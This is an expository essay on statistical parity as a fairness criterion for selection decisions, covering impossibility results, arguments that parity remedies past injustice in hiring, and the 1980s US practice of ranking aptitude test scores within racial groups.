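# Statistical parity as a remedy for past injustice, and the limits of that justification

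## What statistical parity requires and where group differences come from

Statistical parity is a standard of fairness for decisions about who receives things such as jobs, university places, loans or medical treatment. A selection process meets the standard when it selects the same proportion of each group, for example of men and of women. Computer scientists, who relied on it heavily in early research on fair algorithms, also call it demographic parity or independence.

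Defenders of statistical parity often present it as a remedy for injustice. Employers, universities and banks choose people by their records, which often differ between groups for reasons that trace back to discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of wealth in the United States. Black Americans on average own less and earn less than white Americans, so a bank's scoring program may rate the average Black applicant lower even if it has no data on race. Requiring equal acceptance rates would stop past discrimination from carrying over directly into today's lending decisions. It could also lead banks to lend to people who will not be able to repay, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

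### The definition

Decision-makers usually cannot observe the outcome they care about, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or a job candidate will be good at the job. They predict it from recorded facts about the person, called predictive features, which might include repayment history, school grades or years of experience. Leaving group membership out of the record changes little, because other features, like postcode, often reveal it.

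A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, for example the share who would repay a loan. Its acceptance rate is the share who receive the positive decision, so it depends on what the decision-maker does.

Write D = 1 for a positive decision and A for a person's group, which can be a or b. Statistical parity is then the condition

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity requires that members of every group have the same probability of a positive decision. Looser versions allow some difference between the groups' rates, as the four-fifths rule of thumb in US hiring does.

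This formula doesn't include the outcome. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that an auditor can therefore check parity without knowing who would have repaid, which is often impossible to find out for people the bank turned away. They also show that parity is equivalent to a test that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends when an authority uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation. Under that test, each group's share of those picked should match its share of the population.

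Statistical parity requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate, but it doesn't constrain which members receive them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a selector could satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice, for instance when the selector has little data on one of the groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, describe a company that hires from groups a and b at the same rate, but chooses carefully from a and carelessly from b. The people hired from b then perform worse on average, and the company's carelessness gives their group a bad track record.

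### A hundred applicants from each group

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group a and 100 from group b, and that 60 applicants in group a and 30 in group b would repay. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the lender can foresee every outcome and lends to exactly those who would repay. It makes no mistakes, but its acceptance rates are 60% and 30%, which violates statistical parity. In general, a perfect predictor's acceptance rate in each group equals that group's base rate, so it satisfies parity only when the base rates are equal.

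To reach parity the lender must grant the same number of loans in each group. Even if it still knows who will repay, it now has to make errors:

| Loans in each group | Repayers refused in group a | Non-repayers accepted in group b | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the lender makes the same number of loans to each group, any number from 30 to 60 produces 30 errors, which is the difference between the two groups' numbers of repayers. Numbers outside that range produce more. Within the range, the lender can only change which group the errors fall in. At 30 loans each, 30 people in group a lose loans they would have repaid, and nobody in group b gains anything. At 60 loans each, 30 people in group b receive loans on which they will default.

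Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in parity. They write that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since its predictions match what happens. That is persuasive if one takes the outcome as given. Someone who thinks injustice lowered group b's base rate to 30% has reason to resist, because even a perfect prediction of an unjust outcome passes the injustice along.

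### Equal error rates and equal meaning of scores

Two rival families of criteria do refer to the outcome. One requires equal error rates, meaning that the lender accepts the same share of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share of the people who would not. Hardt and colleagues call this equalized odds, and the textbook name is separation. The other, called sufficiency in textbooks, requires that people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. The two came into public conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction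 reoffended in both groups. Both statements can be true of the same program, and generally will be when base rates differ.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, build on proofs by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and by Chouldechova to give the general result. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy at most one of the three criteria (parity, equal error rates, equal meaning) unless it is useless or perfect. They also note that researchers studying educational and employment tests had run into such conflicts by the 1970s.

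The arithmetic is short. A group's acceptance rate is the sum of two products:

acceptance rate = (base rate × share of repayers accepted) + ((1 − base rate) × share of non-repayers accepted)

Now suppose the lender can no longer predict repayment perfectly. It accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, so the error rates are equal. In group a it accepts 48 of the 60 repayers and 8 of the 40 non-repayers, and in group b it accepts 24 repayers and 14 non-repayers. Statistical parity fails because the lender accepts 56% of group a and 38% of group b. Acceptance also doesn't mean the same thing in both groups, since 86% of the accepted applicants in group a will repay, compared with 63% in group b.

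The difference between the acceptance rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the 80% and the 20%. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the lender accepts repayers and non-repayers at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that accepts 30% of good risks and 30% of bad risks from two groups with base rates of 33% and 10%. The bank satisfies both parity and equal error rates, but it selects borrowers no better than a lottery would.

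Parity and equal meaning cannot both hold when base rates differ. If a lender accepts the same share of each group, accepted applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and rejected applicants would also have repaid at the same rate in both groups, then the groups must have the same base rate. When base rates differ, equal error rates and equal meaning can both hold only if the predictor makes no mistakes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves this last result without the older assumption that every combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs. A decision-maker who faces unequal base rates therefore has to choose among these criteria, and the mathematics does not determine which one to choose. For parity, the choice depends on why the base rates differ.

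### From potential to decision

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, proposed to think of a selection process as a passage between what people are really like, what the decision-maker can observe of them, and what it decides. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, put an earlier stage in front, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls a distinction between a person's native endowments and the abilities that develop from them. With a sales job as the example, the stages are:

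| Stage | What belongs to it | In a sales job |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | What a person could become, as of conception | Aptitude for selling |
| Real abilities | What the person can do when the decision falls due | How well the candidate sells now |
| Recorded features | What the decision-maker can see | CV, references, interview notes |
| Decision | The result of the selection | An offer or a rejection |

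In medicine, the second stage is a person's actual health rather than their ability, and the third is their test results and medical file.

Differences between groups can arise at each step. Between potential and real abilities, they come from what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias, the circumstances after conception that turn equal potential into unequal abilities. In their example, two groups start with the same average potential to become good salespeople, but one has less money. Its members more often have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships, so by the time they apply, they really are less skilled on average.

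Life's bias need not be unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no one an injustice, even if the children gain an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Whether a case of life's bias is unjust depends on one's theory of justice, so two people who agree on all the facts about the groups may still disagree about whether it is unjust.

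Measurement bias enters one step later, when real abilities are recorded as features. It is a systematic error that makes one group's records look better or worse than the truth, whereas random error affects everyone's records alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who uses references from previous employers to find reliable staff. If those previous employers judge women unreliable for occasional absences that they overlook in men, equally reliable men and women will have unequal references.

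The remaining entry point is the decision rule, which can produce a gap or widen one already in the records. Friedler and colleagues call a distortion at this step direct discrimination. Barocas and colleagues describe an employer who requires more education than the job needs, knowing that one group is less likely to have that education. The employer never has to mention the group, and every certificate on file may be accurate. Human discretion can have a similar effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2019 study by Albright found that judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations imposed cash bail against those recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

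The records alone seldom show how a gap between groups arose. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Reuben Binns, who writes on the ethics of algorithms, in which women's credit histories show less reliable repayment than men's. Women and men may repay equally well, but lenders may have overlooked more of men's late payments. The histories would then be inaccurate, which is measurement bias. Alternatively, women may find repayment harder because they are more often single parents. The histories would then be accurate, and the gap would come from life's bias. The figures in the bank's files could be identical in both cases. Barocas and colleagues point out more generally that no criterion defined on such figures can determine what caused a disparity, so finding the cause requires investigating how the records were produced.

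Whether equal acceptance rates match repayment depends on which answer is right. Suppose the lender's files mark 60 of the 100 applicants in group a and 30 of the 100 in group b as good risks. If measurement bias accounts for the whole gap, 60 people in group b would repay as well. Equal acceptance rates would then match repayment, although the lender would still have to find the 30 good borrowers its files miss. If life's bias accounts for the gap, only 30 people in group b would repay, and any further loans in that group would go to people who would default, even if the reasons they would default are unfair.

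Friedler and colleagues saw that "we're all equal" could refer either to people's present abilities or to what they would have been like under fairer conditions. They treated the two readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same for both. Hertweck and colleagues separate them. Equal potential is the assumption that groups would have the same average abilities or health if their circumstances had not differed. Groups can have equal potential and still have large, real differences when a decision is made.

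Parity is comparatively easy to justify when two groups have equal abilities but the records are skewed against one of them, because it corrects a mistake about people. It is harder to justify under life's bias, when injustice has made groups with equal potential unequal in ability. The records are then accurate, and equal acceptance rates would override them on moral grounds. The view that equal rates should override the records in all such cases is half of what may be called the injustice rule. The other half is that nothing else justifies parity. The question to test, case by case, is therefore whether two groups should have equal acceptance rates if injustice caused the difference between them.

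## Hiring: the argument that unjust differences call for equal acceptance rates

Hertweck and colleagues give the example of two groups with equal potential as salespeople, one of which, group b, could less often afford unpaid internships. Suppose a firm has 60 sales jobs to fill, and 100 people apply from each group. Because of the missed internships, only 20 applicants from group b meet the firm's standard, compared with 40 from group a. The firm's records are accurate, and nobody there is prejudiced. Should the firm still hire from both groups at the same rate?

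### Two worldviews

Friedler and colleagues observed that every fairness standard rests on assumptions about people's real abilities, which the decision-maker cannot see. They described two opposing sets of assumptions and called them worldviews.

Under the "What You See Is What You Get" worldview, recorded features closely reflect real abilities, so two applicants with similar records are about equally good at selling, whichever group they come from. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people with similar real abilities receive similar decisions. Under this worldview, a firm comes close to meeting that definition by giving similar decisions to people with similar records. A strict yes-or-no decision always falls slightly short of it, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the hiring bar.

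Under "We're All Equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of real abilities, so any large gap in the records comes from the way people measured those abilities. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American university entrance test, worked differently for African American test-takers. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use a stricter version in which the groups are exactly the same. They point out that some assumption is necessary because people usually can't measure the unbiased quantity directly.

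"We're All Equal", the assumption that groups have equal abilities, supports statistical parity. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure non-discriminatory if, in turning real abilities into decisions, it doesn't distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them. They prove that under this assumption, giving the groups equal decisions guarantees non-discrimination in this sense. The guarantee fails if the groups' abilities differ. Suppose group a really is better at selling and the records exaggerate its lead. Equal acceptance rates then remove the real part of the lead along with the exaggeration, and members of group a receive worse decisions than less skilled members of group b. Friedler and colleagues count that as discrimination against group a.

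Hertweck and colleagues draw from this the rule that statistical parity should be enforced if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups have equal real abilities. The "if" half comes from the theorem, and the "only if" half comes from two remarks by Friedler and colleagues: that parity is unfair when the records are accurate, and that anyone who aims at similar outcomes for groups implicitly assumes the groups are equal.

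By this rule, the sales firm should not hire at equal rates, because its records are accurate and the groups' abilities really differ. Hertweck and colleagues doubt that this settles the moral question. "Fair" and "non-discriminatory" are technical terms in the theorem, and their moral connotations come from everyday use. Both definitions also assume that people's real abilities are the right basis for comparison, which needs justifying if injustice has shaped those abilities.

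### From faulty records to unequal circumstances

To reach a moral rule, Hertweck and colleagues look for the reason why measurement bias is unfair, and then check whether the same reason applies to life's bias. They find it in Binns's work on responsibility. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is unfair to make people bear costs because of factors for which they are not responsible.
2. People are not responsible for the errors others make in recording their abilities. Measurement bias should therefore not count against them.
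3. People are not responsible for the circumstances of their birth and upbringing, although these shape what they can do. Life's bias should therefore not count against them either.
4. If two groups have equal potential, one or both of these biases must explain any gap between them, and equal acceptance rates stop the gap from affecting the decision.

An applicant from group b chose to spend her summers waiting tables instead of doing an internship, but only because she needed to pay rent. On this argument, the firm has no more right to hold the missing internship against her than to hold a clerk's typing error against her.

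The step from errors to circumstances is easier to resist than the others. Hertweck and colleagues note that a separate argument against measurement bias, based on merit, doesn't apply to differences in circumstances. If two people contribute equally and an error makes one look better, the other loses a benefit she merits just as much. But the former interns in group a really do sell better, so someone who thinks jobs should go to whoever will do them best can insist that the firm correct its records and still object to equal hiring rates.

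Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks that disputes over fairness measures often come down to disagreement about why groups differ. In his view, the real conflict is between people who attribute group differences to personal choices or another morally harmless cause and people who attribute them to injustice, though it appears to be between those who want to treat similar individuals similarly and those who want to treat groups equally.

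### Which circumstances are unjust

The argument as stated would justify correcting for every kind of life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues think this goes too far, because the reason for correcting a difference doesn't apply if the difference came about justly. They compare two theories of justice that give different accounts of which differences are just.

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust if people are not responsible for them. In the version that Hertweck and colleagues discuss, this applies to inequalities that feasible institutions could have prevented or redressed. Rawls allowed inequalities that reflect people's native endowments and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that they arise under institutions that give the least advantaged the best prospects possible.

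Suppose two salespeople grew up in the same circumstances, and one earns more because she was born outgoing. A luck egalitarian thinks the government should do what it can to offset her advantage, since she did nothing to deserve it. Rawls would let her keep it if her higher productivity also benefits the people at the bottom. The two theories agree in the internship case, since group b's members missed their training because their families had less money, which is a matter of both luck and class.

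Even a luck egalitarian can accept inequalities that result from people's own choices. For example, it is not unjust if an applicant lacks an internship because they chose to travel instead. Choices are a less plausible explanation for a gap between whole groups. Hertweck and colleagues argue that if two groups have equal potential and far more people in one of them make a certain choice, something outside their control must be causing the difference.

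A gap between groups might be just. If reading bedtime stories to children does no one an injustice, and it makes group a's members more articulate and so better at selling, then the part of the gap in sales ability that it causes is just. A luck egalitarian disagrees, because children don't choose their parents.

Luck egalitarians can also approve of life's bias when groups do not have equal potential. For example, a genetic disease may be more common in one population because its members descend from a few founders who carried it. If the health service pays for extra check-ups for that population, it treats the groups differently after conception, which is life's bias by definition, but it also offsets a disadvantage that nobody chose.

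With this restriction to unjust circumstances, the argument yields the injustice rule:

**Statistical parity should be enforced if and only if the groups have equal potential and injustice has made them unequal.**

Hertweck and colleagues define the second condition as measurement bias or unjust life's bias, then set measurement bias aside to focus on unjust life's bias, the harder case. Under this rule, the sales firm should hire at equal rates. They ultimately reject both the "if" and the "only if" in the rule, based on cases about medicine and rescue. The rule is easier to defend in hiring, because almost everyone who applies for a job is better off getting it.

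### Thirty from each group

With 60 jobs and 100 applicants from each group, the injustice rule tells the firm to hire 30 from each.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the bar | 40 | 20 |
| Hired on their records | 40 | 20 |
| Hired under parity | 30 | 30 |
| Above the bar but rejected under parity | 10 | 0 |
| Below the bar but hired under parity | 0 | 10 |

Ten applicants from group a lose jobs they would otherwise have got, and ten from group b get them instead. The firm hires ten people who fall short of its standard, at least at first. The 20 qualified applicants in group b would have been hired either way, and the other 70 in that group are still rejected.

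A good way to defend this result is to compare it with what would have happened without the injustice. Forty members of group b would also have met the standard, so the firm would have had 80 qualified applicants for 60 jobs and would have hired about 30 from each group. About ten of group a's qualified applicants would therefore have missed out anyway, and they have jobs only because group b's members couldn't afford to train.

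This defence works for the number of people hired from each group, but it doesn't show that the right individuals gain and lose. If the firm picks the best applicants in each group, the ten who gain are those who would otherwise have fallen just below the bar, so they may be the members of group b whom poverty held back least. Someone who would have been an outstanding salesperson but has worked nights since she was sixteen may be far below the bar and get nothing. Group a also has poor members. Suppose 20 of its applicants and 60 of group b's couldn't afford an internship. Parity does nothing for those 20, and some of them may lose a job to a richer applicant from group b.

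The firm could avoid this by giving extra credit to anyone who couldn't afford an internship, whatever their group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly, using a publicly agreed measure of how similar any two people are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of getting the job may differ by at most ten percentage points. The measure can take circumstances into account, so that an applicant who couldn't afford an internship counts as equivalent to one with a somewhat better CV. This would raise group b's acceptance rate without requiring it to equal group a's.

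An American employer may also have a legal reason to narrow the gap. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a firm may be liable for discrimination if one group's acceptance rate is less than 80% of another's. If the firm hires 40 people from group a and 20 from group b, group b's rate is 50% of group a's. If it hires 33 and 27, the figure is 82%. Hertweck and colleagues cite a study by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that companies selling hiring software treat the rule of thumb as a hard constraint.

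### Who should bear the cost

The ten displaced applicants did nothing to cause group b's poverty. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Relative notions of fairness*, describe the complaint of a person who now looks better qualified but loses to someone who would have been better qualified if both had enjoyed the same advantages. They trace the disagreement to a question from the economist John Roemer about when the competition for desirable positions starts. If it started by the time applicants were looking for internships, the displaced applicants won fairly. If it starts only once everyone has had a comparable chance to learn the trade, the internships gave them a head start.

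The answer may differ between jobs. Barocas and colleagues suggest that an employer has more reason to go by the record when filling a senior role than when hiring trainees, since people well into their careers have had time to develop and show their abilities. They also discuss desert, the idea that people who have worked to acquire a skill have earned the right to compete on it. A former intern can appeal to desert, and so can someone from group b who learned to sell without any help. So the displaced applicants have a complaint, though it is weaker than it would be if the firm had turned them down out of prejudice. They lose an advantage that they innocently gained from an injustice.

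It is also unclear why a private firm should pay to put the injustice right. Barocas and colleagues distinguish three views of equal opportunity, which differ partly in who pays:

| View | What it requires | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now | Nobody |
| Middle | Discount present differences that past injustice caused | The decision-maker, who may pass it on |
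| Broad | Organise society so that people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well | Taxpayers |

The injustice rule belongs to the middle view, on which decision-makers should avoid compounding earlier injustices. Under the rule, the hiring firm bears the cost. If it trains its ten weaker recruits, they may leave for a competitor before it recovers the expense. The broad view spreads the cost more evenly and deals with the gap before it opens, for example through grants that would let students from group b take internships.

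That is little help to people applying for jobs now, under a government that has not acted. A firm may also be partly responsible for the gap. If it offers unpaid internships, it helped to create the difference among its applicants, and the most direct remedy would be to pay its interns. Barocas and colleagues find the middle view more reasonable where an employer could develop the missing qualification on the job, and a firm can teach selling. They consider it extreme to expect a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it because of past oppression. The case for making the firm pay is therefore strongest when it runs unpaid internships, hires beginners and can train them.

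### Knowing the groups' potential and choosing within them

The injustice rule requires equal potential, but the firm cannot check for it, because by the time people apply for a job, their experiences have already affected it. Barocas and colleagues argue that individual differences in ability and ambition cancel out across large groups. That is plausible for whole populations, but the firm is choosing among applicants. If everyone in group a applies but only the most determined members of group b do, the two sets of applicants may differ in potential even if the populations don't.

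Barocas and colleagues point out the related weakness that parity compares acceptance rates only among people who apply. It still holds if half of one group's would-be applicants stay away, so a firm could discourage people in group b from applying and then hire applicants from both groups at equal rates.

Friedler and colleagues allow that someone may adopt "We're All Equal" as a strategic choice without believing it. Equal potential can likewise serve as a default when nobody knows the truth. Relying on a default weakens the argument for parity somewhat, because the claim that the ten displaced applicants would have lost out in a just world depends on equal potential being true among the applicants, not just assumed.

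Even if all the assumptions hold, parity does not stop the firm from choosing carelessly within group b. Dwork and colleagues also make this objection, giving examples in which parity holds but the treatment of individuals is still "blatantly unfair". They call one version a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the poor results of the people chosen then seem to justify rejecting their group. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that parity is particularly easy to game in order to hide discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a subtler problem, in which a hiring model may favour members of a group for one feature and penalise them for another. The two biases can cancel out, leaving equal acceptance rates even though the model judges the groups by different standards.

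Dwork and colleagues show that treating similar people similarly produces parity only when the groups are already similar overall. For groups that differ more, they give a method, which they call "fair affirmative action", that imposes parity while treating similar individuals as similarly as possible. The sales firm could do something comparable by assessing both groups with equal care and hiring the best 30 from each. Careless selection is therefore a reason to add a second requirement to parity rather than abandon it, and the injustice rule could include one without changing its purpose.

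### Whether fairness requires parity at all

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the objections that Dwork and colleagues and Hardt and colleagues raised and finds the case against parity "rather weak". He also argues that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness. The sales firm illustrates what that role could be. Suppose the firm can tell exactly who will sell well and hires those people, 40 from group a and 20 from group b. It satisfies both rival criteria, equal error rates and scores that mean the same for both groups. Of the three criteria, only parity is sensitive to the fact that group b got half as many jobs as group a.

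Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that no such difference in rates is enough to make a predictive algorithm unfair. He imagines that everyone in a population receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts that a person's coin will land heads whenever its label is above 0.5.

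| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The algorithm uses the only relevant information, ignores the rooms and predicts as accurately as possible. Hedden considers it perfectly fair, but it violates parity even though the base rates are equal. With these coins it also violates equal error rates and several other popular criteria. The only one it cannot violate is calibration within groups, which means that a score of 0.75 corresponds to a 75% chance in each room. Hedden concludes that, except perhaps for calibration, none of these criteria is necessary for fairness.

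Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races or genders, which have been grounds for oppression and influence how people's lives go, but he replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. He also considers people who acquired their features unfairly and then went into the rooms at random, and he finds that the algorithm does not wrong them because of their room. In the sales case, however, people were exposed to the disadvantage because they belonged to group b. Hertweck and three co-authors replied to Hedden, and she summarises their reply in *People are not coins* (2023). They argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The predictions certainly have different bases, since a coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a hiring model estimates an applicant's prospects from other people's careers.

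Hedden's conclusion weakens the injustice rule less than it may seem to, because it concerns predictions and the rule concerns decisions. The sales firm could predict each applicant's performance accurately and then set a lower bar for group b. Hedden lists different thresholds for different groups as one possible response to injustice, along with reparations and changes to the tax system. He rejects the idea that the prediction itself must correct for the injustice. He compares the problem to that of a city that charges drivers to reduce congestion but worries about the effect on the poor. The better solution, he argues, is to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. He concedes that the best policy may be politically impossible, in which case adjusting the algorithm can be the second-best option.

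### Which causes a firm may rely on

The injustice rule requires equal rates if injustice has made the groups unequal, but it doesn't cover cases where injustice explains only part of the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a method that can deal with partial causes. They split the link between group membership and a prediction into three causal routes: a direct route, in which the group itself affects the prediction; an indirect route, through things the group influences, such as education; and a route they call spurious, through features associated with the group but not caused by it, such as age.

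Someone then has to decide which routes the decision-maker may rely on. Plečko and Bareinboim tie this decision to business necessity, the doctrine in American discrimination law that lets an employer use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the job requires it. A forbidden route must have no effect on the prediction, while a permitted route must affect the prediction as much as it affects the real outcome. Permitting no routes leads to statistical parity. Permitting all of them leads to predictive parity, where a given score means the same thing for every group. Many positions lie between the two.

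Plečko and Bareinboim tried this on the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, permitting only the differences linked to age and sex. The direct effect of race on actual reoffending was about zero, but it added about 6 percentage points to the program's predictions for non-white defendants. The indirect effect, through criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, was about 5 points for actual reoffending and nearly 8 for the predictions. The program therefore failed the test on both the direct and indirect effects. When they adjusted the data to remove the two effects, neither was statistically distinguishable from zero in the new predictions. Across the choices they tried, predictions closer to parity were less accurate.

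For the sales firm, suppose that missed internships account for 12 points of the 20-point gap, and that the other 8 arise because group b's applicants happen to be younger and less experienced. If the firm may consider experience but not the missed internships, and the effects simply add up, it should hire 34 from group a and 26 from group b. This fits the restriction to unjust life's bias better than hiring 30 from each group. However, it requires much more knowledge, because the firm would need a correct diagram of what causes what. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the group and the outcome.

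The method doesn't determine which routes to permit. Plečko and Bareinboim call their own choice in the COMPAS test arbitrary and expect society and the law to make that choice in practice. Business necessity and the injustice rule conflict over the internship route. A defender of the injustice rule would not permit it, because poverty kept members of group b out of internships. The firm's lawyers would reply that internships teach people to sell, which the job requires, and a court that agreed would let the firm rely on the difference in internship experience.

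## Job referrals in the 1980s: test scores ranked within each racial group

In the 1980s the US government ran a large programme that gave racial groups roughly equal acceptance rates, though for a different reason from the one in the injustice rule. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports state offices that refer job seekers to employers. About 19.2 million people applied to these offices in programme year 1987, according to the National Academies' *The Public Employment Service*. The service gave the offices the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a decades-old set of tests of cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor skills.

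In 1981 the U.S. Employment Service added tables that ranked each test-taker only against members of the same racial group. The positive decision here was a referral, so the tables equalised racial groups' chances of being referred to an employer, who then chose whom to hire.

### From raw score to percentile

An office combined an applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It converted each score to a percentile using the table for the applicant's group, which was Black, Hispanic or "other" (mostly white and Asian). It then referred applicants in order of percentile. The employer saw the percentile but not the applicant's group.

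*The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, gives the percentiles for a raw score of 300 in one family of skilled jobs. *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account of the programme in the magazine *Reason*, gives them for a bookkeeping job.

| Applicant with a raw score of 300 | Percentile, skilled jobs | Percentile, bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 79 | 83 |
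| Hispanic | 62 | 67 |
| Other | 38 | 45 |

If an office refers everyone at or above the 80th percentile, it refers the top fifth of each group, whatever their raw scores. Ranking within groups therefore amounts to statistical parity with a different raw cutoff for each group. In practice, referral rates were only roughly equal because the percentile tables came from samples of people who already had jobs, and they could differ from the applicants at a particular office.

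Redress for past injustice was not the service's main motive. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court set out in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a test that screens out one racial group more often can be illegal even if the employer meant no harm, unless the test is related to the job. According to Gottfredson, the service feared that the racial gap in GATB scores would scare employers away from a useful test. It also reasoned that employers who wanted a racially balanced workforce would otherwise use methods that hurt productivity more.

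Applicants did not know about the tables. Reason reported that Larry Holman took the test in Virginia in 1989, after his factory in Iowa closed. According to a handout he received, a score of 50 meant he had scored higher than 49% of test-takers nationwide. A company received his low percentiles and made his file inactive.

### What the 1989 study found

After the Justice Department objected to the tables, the two departments agreed in 1986 that the service would stop expanding the system until a scientific committee had reviewed it. The National Research Council published the committee's report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, in 1989.

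The committee measured the test's validity, the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. A validity of 0 would mean that scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 that they predict it perfectly. The committee's estimate averaged 0.3, and for about 90% of the jobs it was between 0.2 and 0.4. Black and Hispanic applicants scored on average between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation below the majority. A gap of one standard deviation puts the average member of the lower-scoring group at the 16th percentile of the higher-scoring one. With a validity of 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile on the test will on average be at about the 38th percentile in job performance.

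The committee found that Black and white workers with the same score performed about equally well, and that the test, if anything, slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance. Yet it screened out capable Black workers more often than capable white workers, for a reason unrelated to race as such.

Suppose one group scores a full standard deviation lower on average and the validity is 0.3. The groups' average job performance then differs by only 0.3 standard deviations. Now compare two workers, one from each group, who do the job equally well. Because performance and scores are only loosely linked, each worker's score tends to lie near the average of their own group. In the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the chapter on this problem, the committee gives the expected difference between their scores as

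(1 − r²) × m

where r is the validity and m is the gap between the groups' average scores. Here it comes to 0.91 standard deviations, so equal performance on the job removes less than a tenth of the gap on the test. Any single cutoff will therefore exclude more of the good workers in the lower-scoring group.

The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters who had already been hired, using arbitrary cutoffs to sort them into passes and fails and into good and poor workers:

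| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 | 8 |
| Good workers who failed it | 11 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed it | 9 | 5 |
| Poor workers who failed it | 11 | 24 |

The test would have rejected 15% of the good white carpenters and 50% of the good Black ones. Among carpenters who passed, 13% of the white ones and 38% of the Black ones were poor workers. The first comparison, of error rates, makes the test look unfair to Black carpenters, while the second, of how well a pass predicts good work, makes it look unfair to white ones. The 2016 dispute over COMPAS involved the same two kinds of comparison. The carpenter figures come from a small sample, and they depend on supervisors having rated Black and white workers by the same standard, which the committee could not guarantee.

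### Test error or past discrimination

The committee recommended that the service keep adjusting scores "because the effects of imperfect prediction fall more heavily on minority applicants". Its main reason was therefore test error. It cited discrimination to explain why this burden matters, arguing that the test's failings should not fall most heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination".

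The two grounds lead to different adjustments. If test error is the reason, the adjustment should shrink as the test improves. The committee's formula gives the share of the gap that an adjustment would close:

| Validity of the test | Share of the gap closed to correct for test error | Share closed under the injustice rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
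| 0.8 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the groups have equal potential and that injustice explains the whole gap. At the GATB's validity, ranking within groups gives almost the same results as adjusting for test error, which is why the committee could recommend it as a simple way to correct for that error. In the committee's example, the validity was 0.2, the gap was 0.9 standard deviations and the office referred 20% of majority applicants. It would have referred 4% of minority applicants using raw scores, 19% using the error-based adjustment and 20% using ranking within groups. The correlation between the scores used and job performance fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee considered this loss trivial if employers hire one applicant in three, but larger if they have ten or twenty candidates per job.

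Correcting for test error can be justified even if the groups differ in potential or the gap didn't arise unjustly. It also requires less of employers, because the justification is that many of the people rejected could do the job. A rule meant to remedy past injustice would require equal rates even with a perfect test, when every additional person accepted from the lower-scoring group would perform worse than someone turned away.

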